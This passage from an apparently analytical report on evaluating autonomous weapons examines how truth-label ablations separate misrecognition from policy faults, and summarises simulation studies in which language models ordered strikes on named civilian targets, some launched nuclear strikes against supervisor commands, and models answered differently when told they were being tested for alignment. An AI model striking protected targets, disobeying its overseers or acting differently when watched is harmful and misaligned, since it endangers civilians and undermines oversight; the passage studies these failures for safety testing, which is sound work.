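The order matters because some violations have more than one possible remedy. Suppose the 48 own-perception violations divide as follows, and the reference policy creates no new ones:

| What prevents the violation | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Truth labels only | 34 |
| The reference policy only | 4 |
| Either one alone | 8 |
| Only both together | 2 |

Either change alone would prevent, for example, a violation in which the classifier labels an ambulance correctly but with only 55% confidence, and the drone fires because its policy ignores protected labels below 60%. Truth labels would raise the confidence to 100%, and the reference policy would follow the label at any confidence. Both changes would be needed if the classifier mislabelled an ambulance as a truck and the policy allowed attacks even on correctly labelled ambulances. The Shapley shares are equivalent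 to 37 scenarios for perception and 11 for the policy, but they don't show that the two parts interact in 10 of the scenarios.

Wan and colleagues built their diagnostic tool on the assumption that only one component is at fault. If a violation persists when every component except the planner is ideal, the tool attributes it to the planner. If the violation disappears, the tool rules out the planner and tests the other components one at a time. It identified the right component for all eight real bugs in its benchmark and for every fault that the researchers inserted. However, seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, and each inserted fault affected one component, so the benchmark did not test mixed causes. They argue that two independent faults in one violation are very unlikely because self-driving cars can travel up to 18,000 miles between human interventions. That argument does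 not carry over to a drone that commits violations in 12% of scenarios. The tool would also rule out the drone's policy as the cause in the 8 scenarios where either change alone was enough to prevent the violation.

Attributing each violation to the first error in the chain is no more reliable. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), which studies language models working in stages, assigns a wrong answer to the earliest stage whose mistake was not corrected later. In the invented example, the classifier made at least one error in 45 of the 48 scenarios with violations. A team using the first-error rule would attribute all 45 to perception, although giving the system truth labels prevented only 42.

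Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, also warn that the first component to fail may not be the cause. Their method, which they applied to a railway inspection system, scores each component by how often it fails its own checks when the whole system fails. Testers can use this score to decide where to look first, but it only measures association. A classifier that often fails in dust would score highly even if the policy would have committed the same violations with correct labels.

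### Repairs that make the whole system worse

The calculations so far compare the existing classifier with a perfect one. Developers can usually make only partial repairs, and improving one part of a system can make its overall results worse.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied software that writes image captions in three stages. A detector lists words for what the image contains, a language model turns them into candidate captions, and a reranker chooses the best one. For 1,000 images, paid online workers corrected the output of selected stages. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, and workers then judged the final captions.

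| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by the equivalent of 7 images in 1,000. This drop could be chance, but individual cases show how corrections could make captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse because the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and mentioned a person instead.

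The experiment also contradicted the designers' expectation that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of repairs, because fixing only one of two closely linked parts may bring little improvement.

Retraining the later stages does not always solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, tested a system that detects cars using depth estimated from a pair of camera images. They replaced the depth model with one that had a lower average error and retrained the car detector to match, but the detection score fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. With perfect depth information, the score rose to 68.06.

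A test with perfect inputs would therefore have identified depth as the part to improve, yet the next improvement made detection worse. The 9.5-point drop in the drone example likewise does not predict what a somewhat better classifier will do.

A drone's policy may also depend on a fault in its old classifier. Suppose the old classifier was underconfident, so that labels it scored at 60% were right 95% of the time, and developers let the drone fire on any label scored above 55%. If a new classifier's scores were accurate, labels it scored at 60% would be right only 60% of the time, and the drone would fire on many more wrong labels if the threshold stayed at 55%. Developers should therefore repeat the own-perception runs after every change to the classifier, even if its accuracy has improved.

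### Examining each persisting violation

A persisting violation shows that the simulator's record contained the correct label. It does not show that the policy had that label, on the right object, when it decided to fire. Before calling any of the 6 persisting violations policy-level, testers should check the log of the truth-label run for five other explanations:

| Possible explanation | What the log would show | What to report |
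|---|---|---|
| Stale label | A fighter's surrender became recognisable at second 7, but the policy still had "lawful target" at second 9 | Delay in updating the label |
| Wrong track | The label "ambulance" was attached to the truck beside it | Tracking or label-matching error |
| Aiming error | The policy selected a truck, but the missile hit an ambulance 15 metres away | Aiming or guidance error |
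| Label arrived after release | The policy received "ambulance" 0.3 seconds after firing | Timing error, unless the policy is also at fault |
| Missing status | The policy received "person", with no input that could represent surrender | Missing information |

When a label arrives late, the violation still counts as policy-level if the missile could have been diverted after the label arrived. Under the doubt rule, it also counts as policy-level if the policy fired before it had any label.

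An aiming error changes the violation count as well as the diagnosis. Since the drone did not aim at the ambulance, the team should remove the strike from that count and assess the harm separately.

If none of the five explanations applies, the violation is policy-level, and developers need to find which part of the policy caused it. *ROCAS* (2024), a tool for analysing simulated driving accidents, traced several crashes to planning and linked them to particular settings, such as the distance at which a car yields.

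The reference policy serves as a cross-check because it would also have fired if given a stale label or a label on the wrong track. Its rate of 0% with truth labels suggests that all 6 persisting violations in the invented example will pass the examination. If it had committed violations in 3 scenarios, testers should have examined the logs from those scenarios first. Testers still need to examine the logs in any case, since the reference policy may have avoided a fault by chance or by taking a different route.

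Some violations cannot be assigned to perception or policy from the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which addresses failures in AI systems that write software, recommends leaving a failure unassigned when the record does not isolate one origin, and naming the missing observation. A weapons team can do the same. If the log for one of the 6 scenarios has a gap in the track just before release, the team should report 6 persisting violations: 5 policy-level and 1 unresolved because the track record is incomplete.

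## Experiments in which the decision-maker was told what each target was

A decision-maker cannot mistake a hospital for a barracks if the target is labelled "Civilian Hospital". Several researchers have tested AI systems this way, although none tested an actual weapon. They gave written scenarios to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and recorded which attacks the models ordered, recommended or refused to help with.

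*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a truth-label run, which consisted of 90 simulations of an air war involving six invented nations. The design is adapted from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which examined how readily language models escalate a crisis. In each simulation, one language model controlled all six nations and received a separate briefing for each, containing profiles of the nations and the events so far. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, with each turn representing a day, and every nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30.

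Half of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets: "Refugee Camp", "Civilian School", "Religious Gathering", "Civilian Hospital" and "Residential City". (One table in the paper lists a commercial airport instead of the school.) The catalogue describes the hospital strike as destroying a medical complex and ending emergency care in the area. The decision-maker was given these names directly and did not rely on a sensor or classifier to identify the targets.

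### How often the models struck civilian targets

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, setting ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Every model ordered strikes on civilian targets in some of its simulations. The strike counts below combine all six nations.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
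|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

The intervals are wide, and only some of the differences are statistically significant. Gemini-2.5 ordered about a quarter as many civilian strikes as LLaMA-3.1, the only significant difference in the number of strikes. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 were both significantly less likely than LLaMA-3.1 to order any civilian strike in a simulation. They did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, and civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region.

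The civilian strikes came in clusters. Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90 came from 27 strikes in just five simulations. In simulations with at least one civilian strike, each model averaged roughly five. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they started to strike civilians, and much less in how many strikes followed. The strikes may have clustered because each briefing included the history of earlier actions, so the first strike could lead to retaliation or imitation.

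Civilian strikes also became more common as the war went on, occurring on 2.5% of days in the first four days of the simulations and 25.3% in the last five (47.3% for LLaMA-3.1). Drinkall's significance test overstates the certainty of this rise because it treats days in the same simulation as independent when they share a history, but the rise appears in all three models. If every simulation had ended after day 4, the data would contain only about 5% of the days with a civilian strike. A weapons team that stops its truth-label runs after the first encounter could miss violations in the same way.

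Even so, the models avoided civilian targets most of the time. A program that chose its actions at random would have ordered about 43 civilian strikes per simulation. The models struck dual-use targets 5 to 16 times as often as civilian ones, although the list offered five of each. This suggests that the labels affected the models' decisions, which is what a swapped-label run is meant to check, but the models still attacked some targets labelled as civilian.

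### No rule against striking civilians

The published prompts contain no rule against attacking civilians and do not mention the law of war. They tell the model that it is a nation's decision authority and should consider the nation's objectives and treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. Some of the national profiles favour force. Oceana, which starts the war, is ready to escalate and regards most diplomacy as a stalling tactic.

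The civilian strikes are therefore evidence of what the models tend to do when given that list of actions, those roles and no prohibition. The models did not break a stated rule, because they were not given one. Drinkall also notes that only humans have duties under the law of war. The strike counts measure how often the models chose actions that would raise legal concerns if a human approved them.

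In a perfect-perception test, an attack can count as a policy-level violation even if the system was never given the rule, but the fix depends on whether it was. For example, a drone might destroy a correctly labelled ambulance. If its orders were to destroy every vehicle on the road, developers can start by adding an exception for ambulances. If the orders already contained that exception, developers have to change the policy or add a separate mechanism that blocks the attack.

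Adding an instruction such as "Do not attack civilians or civilian objects" to Drinkall's simulation could separate a model's disposition to attack civilians from its disobedience of a rule against doing so. If the strikes stopped, however, the rule might not be the reason. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told them they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered every model's average rating, and the overall average fell from 20.72 to 7.29, although the sentence contained no rule about war.

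A rule against attacking civilians could also make a model respond as if it were being tested. A rerun therefore needs to compare the original prompt with two variants, one that adds a sentence about testing and one that adds the rule. If the rule reduces strikes on civilians more than the sentence about testing does, the models are probably responding to the rule's content.

The list of actions may also have influenced the results. Drinkall acknowledges that offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged aggression, and a list that includes "Civilian Hospital" presents a hospital as a possible target. But the list gives no military reason to attack it. In a scenario where an ambulance blocks the route to a missile launcher, the mission provides a reason to break the rule, and these models might have struck more often. The models gave a short reason for each decision, but Drinkall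 left the analysis of those reasons to later research, so it is unclear why they chose civilian targets.

### Knowing a rule and refusing a request

GPT-4o did well in two other tests of the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. One question, on proportionality, concerns an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. GPT-4o answered 95.4% correctly, tying for the highest score.

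Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether models would refuse to help a user violate the law. They sent eight models 322 requests that conflicted with rules of customary law, such as a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. Each request was a single message with no follow-up. Three language models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request, GPT-4o refused 98.76%, and Mistral Large refused the fewest, at 88.82%. Mavi and colleagues found that weaknesses persisted when requests used technical language or asked for computer code.

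GPT-4o refused 98.76% of the requests from Mavi and colleagues but struck civilians in about a third of Drinkall's simulations, partly because each simulation gave it many opportunities to do so. With six nations and 14 days, it made 84 decisions per simulation, so its average of 1.50 civilian strikes is about 1.8 per 100 decisions. It failed to refuse about 1.2 of every 100 requests from Mavi and colleagues. These two rates measure different things, but they are much closer than the original figures make them look. The same arithmetic applies to any weapon that makes many decisions on a mission. If it had a 1% chance of a violation at each of 84 independent decisions, 57% of its missions would contain at least one.

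The tasks also differ. Mavi and colleagues' requests describe the unlawful act, and the model only has to decline, whereas Drinkall's models had to decide what to do next and could propose an unlawful act themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the refusals encouraging but warns that they may not persist over several turns or when a system acts with high autonomy. Both conditions would apply to an autonomous weapon. A weapon ordered to destroy trucks is never asked to attack an ambulance, so it has no unlawful request to refuse.

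### Newer models and scenarios that mention the law

No rerun of Drinkall's simulation with newer models appears to have been published. The closest newer test is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The models wrote their own plans instead of choosing from a list. In the published sample, a government force has to reopen a supply road that rebels control from a six-storey building. The prompt identifies the maternity hospital behind the building as a protected site, and the model has to explain how its plan handles humanitarian law. This comes closer to stating a rule than Drinkall's prompts do, but does not specify which attacks are forbidden.

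Li and colleagues measured compliance as the share of legal constraints that a model's plans met. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Across all models, 38% of violations involved disproportionate force, 27% were attacks on protected sites and 19% were indiscriminate attacks on civilians. The small models often authorised direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

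Three language models scored the plans against checklists written by military lawyers. When Li and colleagues checked this method on 27 scenarios, individual models using the checklists agreed with human experts 85 to 93% of the time. Differences of a few points between models could therefore come from scoring errors.

Li and colleagues conclude that most violations occurred because models failed to recognise a legal constraint, rather than because they deliberately broke it. Their evidence is that the models that mentioned more of the constraints also complied with more. This correlation is weak support, because a more capable model may do better at both. A stronger test would check, for each violation, whether the model had mentioned the relevant constraint beforehand.

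A sample answer published by Li and colleagues shows that mentioning a constraint may not be enough to satisfy it. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that its plan protected the hospital and ruled out firing explosive shells at the building next to it, but the plan also had snipers shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that vehicles stood in the courtyard beside the hospital, and that the explosions would probably cause the mass casualties the model said it was avoiding. The model had the correct label and had discussed the rule but failed to work out what its order would do, which Sparrow and colleagues would call poor reasoning.

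Li and colleagues also compressed the small models by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits, which helps a model fit on limited hardware. On the same scenarios and named targets, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% at 16 bits to 7.5% at 4 bits. Compliance also fell by more than 20 percentage points in the other two small models. Since the target labels had not changed, the extra violations came from compressing the decision-maker. A weapons team should therefore test the exact version of the software that the weapon will carry.

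The closest evidence of models disobeying an explicit instruction concerns nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 models in simulated settings and found that some launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. Misrecognition does not explain those launches, but the command restricted the use of a weapon and did not identify a protected target.

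The *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten explicit rules of engagement for a language-model system that guards a checkpoint. One limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects noncombatants are present, and another prevents an operator's instructions from overriding the rules. Adding rules like these to Drinkall's prompts would directly test whether a model attacks named civilian targets after being ordered not to.

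### Why the results give no rate for a weapon

Drinkall's experiment supports the narrow claim that a decision-maker may strike a protected target even when it has been correctly identified. The three models ordered about 176 strikes on targets that the prompts named as civilian, so recognition errors cannot explain those strikes. Li and colleagues' results suggest that newer models also violate targeting rules when a scenario identifies protected sites, although their measure is less direct. Neither study shows how often a weapon would do the same.

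Rates in such simulations depend heavily on the design, and two 2026 studies of nuclear decisions reached very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose one of five responses to a crisis, from no escalation to nuclear use. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of its answers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models led opposing states through crises over many turns, choosing from a list of 30 actions. Payne described nuclear use across the 21 games as "near-universal", according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A game offers many opportunities to use a nuclear weapon and an opponent who may use one first, while each benchmark question calls for one decision.

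Results can also vary when only the order of the answers changes. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the options. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

Drinkall's models also made higher-level decisions than a weapon's policy would. Each acted for a whole nation, and the choice "Civilian Hospital" stood for an entire air strike. The simulation had no moving targets, no bystanders near a military target and no chance to divert a missile at the last moment. A drone's policy may not be a language model, and one trained with rewards to act on sensor tracks could fail quite differently. Even for language models, the figures are dated because newer versions have superseded all three models.

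Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, raise a related objection about AI systems that recommend targets to people. A model that performs acceptably in a static test may behave very differently in a targeting operation, where it produces thousands of outputs and people have only seconds to judge each one. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the model together with its data, interface, human operators and command structure. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous weapon, because its policy works with particular sensors, orders and time limits.

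The experiment also has no run in which the models had to identify targets themselves, so Drinkall's civilian strikes cannot be counted as violations that persisted after recognition was perfected. The data cannot show what share of violations would remain with perfect recognition, or how many more would occur if the models could mistake a hospital for a barracks.

Language models that accept images can be tested both with pictures of targets and with written labels that identify them. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) simulated drones defending an area and gave models images of birds and civilian drones as well as hostile intruders. As commander, GPT-6.1 Sol sent a defender after a bird or civilian drone in 2 of the 361 decision rounds in which it saw one. The researchers also repeated simulations with the same random seeds, changing only the intruders' images so that each intruder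 looked like a bird. Testers could use the same method to replace the images of birds and civilian drones with written labels and check whether GPT-6.1 Sol still sent defenders after them.

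## What the test misses when perception and policy are trained together

In the simulations where language models chose targets by name, the prompt always included the name. A drone's policy may have no such input. The perfect-perception ablation works only if recognition produces a label and the policy bases its decision on that label. Developers can arrange this by finishing the classifier before training the policy on its output. If they train both parts together, correcting a bad decision also changes how the system processes images.

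Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one such driving system, VeteranAD, in *Perception in Plan*. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce a single number, the total loss:

```
total loss = λ1 × map error  + λ2 × object-box error
           + λ3 × path error + λ4 × path-choice error
```

The λ weights balance the terms. The first two terms measure perception, and the last two measure how well the system plans a path and chooses among several candidates. The same image-processing layers feed all four terms, so training to reduce planning error also changes those layers. In a weapon, a mission reward, such as points for each target destroyed, would replace the path terms. Joint designs are attractive because they can perform well. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving data, VeteranAD scored 90.2 out of 100, compared with 88.3 for the best of ten earlier systems.

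Joint training can distort the ablation's results in four ways, some of which make the policy look worse than it is and some better. The evidence comes from driving software, image classifiers and artificial data, and none from weapons.

### Labels that the policy never reads

A jointly trained drone may display the label "truck" beside a vehicle while its policy works from features, the long lists of numbers that the network computes from an image. The label is then a side output:

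```
camera → features → policy → fire or hold fire
             └────→ label on the display
```

Suppose dust makes an ambulance's features resemble those of a truck. The drone displays "truck" and fires. In the truth-label run, the display changes to "ambulance", but the features the policy acts on stay the same, so the drone fires again. Testers record a persisting violation and wrongly blame the policy for an error in the features.

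Some driving systems are trained to produce labels that the driving policy never reads. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, use object detection and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) only during training. They discard both before the car drives, so the test has no label to replace. *UniDrive-WM* (2026) describes a driving model that uses its detection output to report detection scores and keeps its other perception outputs only to improve the shared features. Planning got worse when the developers switched off detection training, so learning to produce a label can help a policy even if the policy never reads it.

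A model can also write an explanation that doesn't determine its action. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to write its reasoning about a traffic scene and then plan a path. When they replaced the driving decision in that reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue, its closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. In another test, they reversed the sideways direction of the car's recent movement in the model's text input. In every sample they inspected, the model still gave correct reasons for one manoeuvre but then planned the opposite one.

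The model relied mostly on its speed, past path and route. It scored 92.54 when trained without images and 79.19 when trained without those text inputs. Continuing the current movement for three seconds is often good driving, so the experiment may understate how much a model uses its reasoning in other tasks. Even so, an entry of "ambulance, hold fire" in a weapon's log is not evidence that the policy used those words.

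The swapped-label run can show that the policy does not read a label. It is harder to tell whether the visible labels were good enough to prevent the violations, but research on UniAD, a jointly trained driving system, suggests a way. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) fed UniAD's perception outputs to sixteen textbook planners, and nine drove better than UniAD's own planner. UniAD's outputs therefore contained information that its planner ignored or used badly. If a reference policy given the drone's visible labels commits far fewer violations than the drone's own policy, then the drone's policy also ignored or misused information in those labels.

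Testers might try to replace the features instead, but a simulator stores no true value for a feature. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) used a new encoding to give information about the true scene to the planner of VAD, another jointly trained system. VAD's driving score rose only from 44.31 to 48.76. The gain may have been small because the planner was weak or because the new encoding suited it poorly.

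### Corrected labels beside uncorrected features

Some policies receive both the label and the features. The features may contain information that the label omits, such as raised hands when the only available label is "person". This extra information is called leakage. When testers correct the label but leave the features unchanged, the policy may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

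Suppose the test changes the label from "truck" to "ambulance" but leaves the features of a truck. The policy might follow the features and fire, or respond in a way that neither input would cause alone. Violations caused by this mismatch make the policy look worse than it is. The mismatch can also make it look better than it is, by preventing an attack the policy would have made if the label and features had both indicated an ambulance.

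Researchers have studied this problem in concept-based models, image classifiers that base their decisions on human-readable labels. A model that identifies birds first predicts labels such as "has red wing" and "has hooked beak", then uses them to choose a species. A user can correct a wrong label and see whether the answer improves. Since the labels rarely capture everything that distinguishes the species, many models have an extra channel that carries unlabelled information to the final stage. Correcting a label usually leaves that channel unchanged.

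In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a label can increase such a model's error without limit. Their proof uses a small artificial model whose correct answer is:

```
Y = C + bU
```

C is a labelled fact and U is an unlabelled one, and each is either 0 or 1. The number b can be anything above 1. The model predicts C, sometimes wrongly, and sends a hint through the extra channel. The hint is 0 if U equals the predicted label and 1 if it differs. The final stage computes U from the label and the hint.

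Take b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct answer is 1. The model wrongly predicts that C is 0:

| | Label for C | Hint | Value worked out for U | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The hint described U relative to the wrong label, so correcting the label reversed the hint's meaning. If the label is wrong with probability p, the correction raises the mean squared error from p to b²p. With p = 0.05 and b = 10, the error rises from 0.05 to 5.

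A weapon's violation rate cannot exceed 100%. In the artificial model, corrections have no effect when the label was already right. If using true labels changes only the wrong labels, new violations of this kind can occur only in scenarios where the classifier made a mistake. Testers can check the logs for such mistakes.

#### How often corrections did harm

Verghese and colleagues measured how often corrections harm trained models by correcting labels one at a time in many different orders. An order counted as harmful if, at any point, the error was higher than with no corrections. They first used artificial data with five labelled facts and 2 to 15 unlabelled ones. Without protective training, 84% of the orders were harmful. Harm was more common when the answer depended more on the unlabelled facts.

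They then used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They chose 80 different sets of 50 labels, trained models on each set, and tested every model with the same 512 random orders of correction. Some models had an addition to their training that Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) had proposed in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. This "endpoint loss" penalises wrong answers given after every label has been corrected. Verghese and colleagues' own remedy, the "monotonic loss", penalises each single correction that makes the answer worse:

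```
penalty = max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)
```

During training, the program picks a random set of labels to correct, then one more label, and calculates the penalty for the extra correction. The penalty can change the extra channel and the final stage but not the label predictions, because otherwise the model might reduce the penalty by predicting the labels less accurately.

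Without protection, correcting all 50 labels raised the average error by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, correcting them lowered the error by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a harmful point. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%. It also cut the largest rise in error along the way from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. The models identified about 78% of the birds correctly with or without protection, although their label predictions were slightly less accurate with it.

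About half of the orders were still harmful after the remedy, but an order counts as harmful if it raises error at all, so the 92.6% cut is the more informative result.

A truth-label run that replaces only the target's class corrects perception only partly, because any errors in position, tracking and features remain. Developers have to include the remedy when they train the weapon, because testers who retrain the policy are no longer testing the one the weapon uses.

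#### The dispute over benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the newer paper, argues that leakage can be benign and that accurate models often need it. On a bird task with only 22 labels, a model with a large extra channel was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the labels. The two models also used the labels similarly, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the most weight in choosing each species. The overlap fell to 2.0 when Espinosa Zarlenga trained the leaky model without the endpoint loss.

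Espinosa Zarlenga sets two conditions for benign leakage. "Sufficiency" means that the extra channel contains all the relevant information that the labels omit. "Localisation" means that the information about each label is in the part of the model that a correction overwrites. Corrections harm Verghese and colleagues' artificial model even though it meets localisation exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency if label errors are rare enough.

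Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on how the final stage uses its inputs. Much of the case for leakage therefore still holds despite the proof. The bird experiment is stronger evidence against the proposed training method, which worked when users corrected every label but often failed when they corrected only some.

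Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose removing the leakage instead, by penalising any information a labelled component carries beyond its label. They point out that standard training requires each component to predict its label but does not stop it from carrying other information. In their tests, correcting several labels could increase a standard model's error.

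Removing leakage can reduce accuracy. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds, and from 99.9% to 24.9% on images of simple objects whose labels revealed little about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues regard this loss as a sign that the model relies less on unlabelled information, rather than as a defect.

Removing leakage helps testers because, if the label is all the policy receives about an object's type, a truth label corrects all of that information. But removing leakage from a weapon could get people killed. If a drone's only label for people is "person", the policy may receive information about raised hands only through the features. Developers should add a label for surrender before they restrict the features.

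### A policy adapted to its classifier's mistakes

Suppose a drone's classifier nearly always labels ambulances "van". During joint training, the policy loses points whenever it destroys an ambulance, so it learns to spare vans. The label "ambulance" appears too rarely for the policy to learn a response to it. In the truth-label run, every ambulance has that unfamiliar label, and the drone fires at some of them.

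These new violations make the policy look worse than it is in service, where its classifier would keep labelling ambulances "van". The result is still a useful warning, because a more accurate classifier could cause the same attacks.

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical example in which two components make errors that cancel out. Replacing one with a perfect version makes the final result worse, even after retraining the final stage. Nushi and colleagues warn of such failures when developers have tuned a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes.

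Wu and colleagues' experiments give less reason to expect harm from perfect inputs. Their system detected pedestrians as well as cars. With one of the two detectors they tried, the improved depth model lowered the pedestrian score from 34.42 to 27.64, even after retraining. The new depth estimates were probably noisier for distant pedestrians, which made it harder to train the detector to recognise pedestrians. When they trained the detector only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new depth model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. Perfect depth gave a much higher score, 55.19.

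However, Wu and colleagues retrained the detector after changing the depth model, whereas an ablation does not retrain the policy. A policy that has adapted to one classifier therefore cannot adapt to the truth labels.

Developers sometimes train a planner to tolerate perception errors. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) added controlled noise to a driving planner's inputs during training to make it less sensitive to unstable detections. Varied noise is less likely to cause new violations than a habitual error, because the policy still receives some correct labels during training. A policy that nearly always received "van" for an ambulance has rarely received the label "ambulance".

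A new violation could also come from a mismatch between the corrected label and the uncorrected features. To tell the two causes apart, testers can examine the few runs in which the drone used its own perception and the classifier output "ambulance". The label and features in those runs come from the same image, so they should agree. If the drone still fires, the policy responds badly to the label itself. If it fires only when testers insert the label, a mismatch is more likely.

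### Rewards that change what the system recognises

Mission reward can also affect recognition itself. Suppose a drone gains R points for destroying a lawful target, loses c points for destroying a protected one, and scores zero for holding fire. If p is the probability that a vehicle is a lawful target, firing pays on average when:

```
pR − (1 − p)c > 0
     p(R + c) > c
            p > c / (R + c)
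```

With R = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.9 when c = 9. Suppose the drone's camera shows an ambulance through dust, and p is only 0.6 given the image. Firing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when c = 1, but 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 points when c = 9.

In a system with separate parts, the classifier can report p and the policy can apply the threshold. Joint training can move the threshold into the classifier, because a network can maximize its reward by outputting "target" exactly when firing has a higher expected reward than holding fire. Given the same image and equally strong evidence, the classifier would then label the ambulance a target if developers had trained it with c = 1, but not with c = 9.

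Consider 100 vehicles that all look like this one, of which 60 are military trucks and 40 are ambulances. The policy attacks whatever has the label "target" and spares whatever has the label "ambulance":

| Cost c | Threshold | Trucks destroyed, own perception | Ambulances destroyed, own perception | Ambulances destroyed, truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
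| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the two lower penalties, truth labels prevent all 40 attacks on ambulances, so the ablation attributes them to misrecognition and makes the policy look better than it is. But the attacks result from a reward that puts a low value on protected life. Developers could have prevented them with the same camera by training with c = 9, although the drone would then also have spared the 60 trucks.

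The uncertain-label run is meant to catch a policy that fires on weak evidence, but it can miss this fault because the threshold is now inside the classifier, whose output the run replaces.

The classifier's mistakes may indicate whether the reward influenced its labels. A threshold of 0.5 is hard to detect because a classifier trained only for accuracy would also choose the more likely of two labels. A threshold of 0.2 is easier to detect. The network would label a vehicle a target even when it was 75% likely to be an ambulance, so testers would find many ambulances labelled as targets and few trucks labelled as ambulances. The same imbalance can arise if the training images contained too few ambulances, so it does not prove that the reward was responsible.

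Testers cannot calculate the threshold from c alone. If the drone also loses d points for letting a lawful target escape, firing has the higher expected reward when p exceeds c / (R + c + d). With R = 1, c = 9 and d = 8, the threshold is back at 0.5. Testers therefore need to see the whole reward, because a developer could report a heavy penalty for hitting ambulances while another part of the reward cancels much of its effect.

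The size of the effect also depends on how much weight training gives to correct labels. When that weight is small, the mission reward dominates and the labels can become less accurate.

Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues show that developers can train a network to discard information a task does not need. One part of their method suppresses information about sky, vegetation and buildings while preserving information about roads, vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lights. Another trains the network to represent scenes similarly when they call for similar driving. The first part alone raised their main driving model's score from 46.3 to 46.7, and the second alone raised it to 47.7.

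If training suppressed a weapon's information about buildings, it could also remove information about the red cross on a hospital roof. If c were zero, the best action would be the same for trucks and ambulances, so the mission reward would not train the network to distinguish them. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues chose which categories to keep, but a mission reward could remove similar information without anyone deciding that hospital markings were irrelevant.

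#### Firing without a closer look

The same reward can also distort recognition during a mission if the policy controls its sensors. VeteranAD gathers image information along candidate paths, so its plan helps determine which parts of the scene the model processes. A drone's policy might similarly control where the camera points, when it zooms in and whether the drone flies past a vehicle again.

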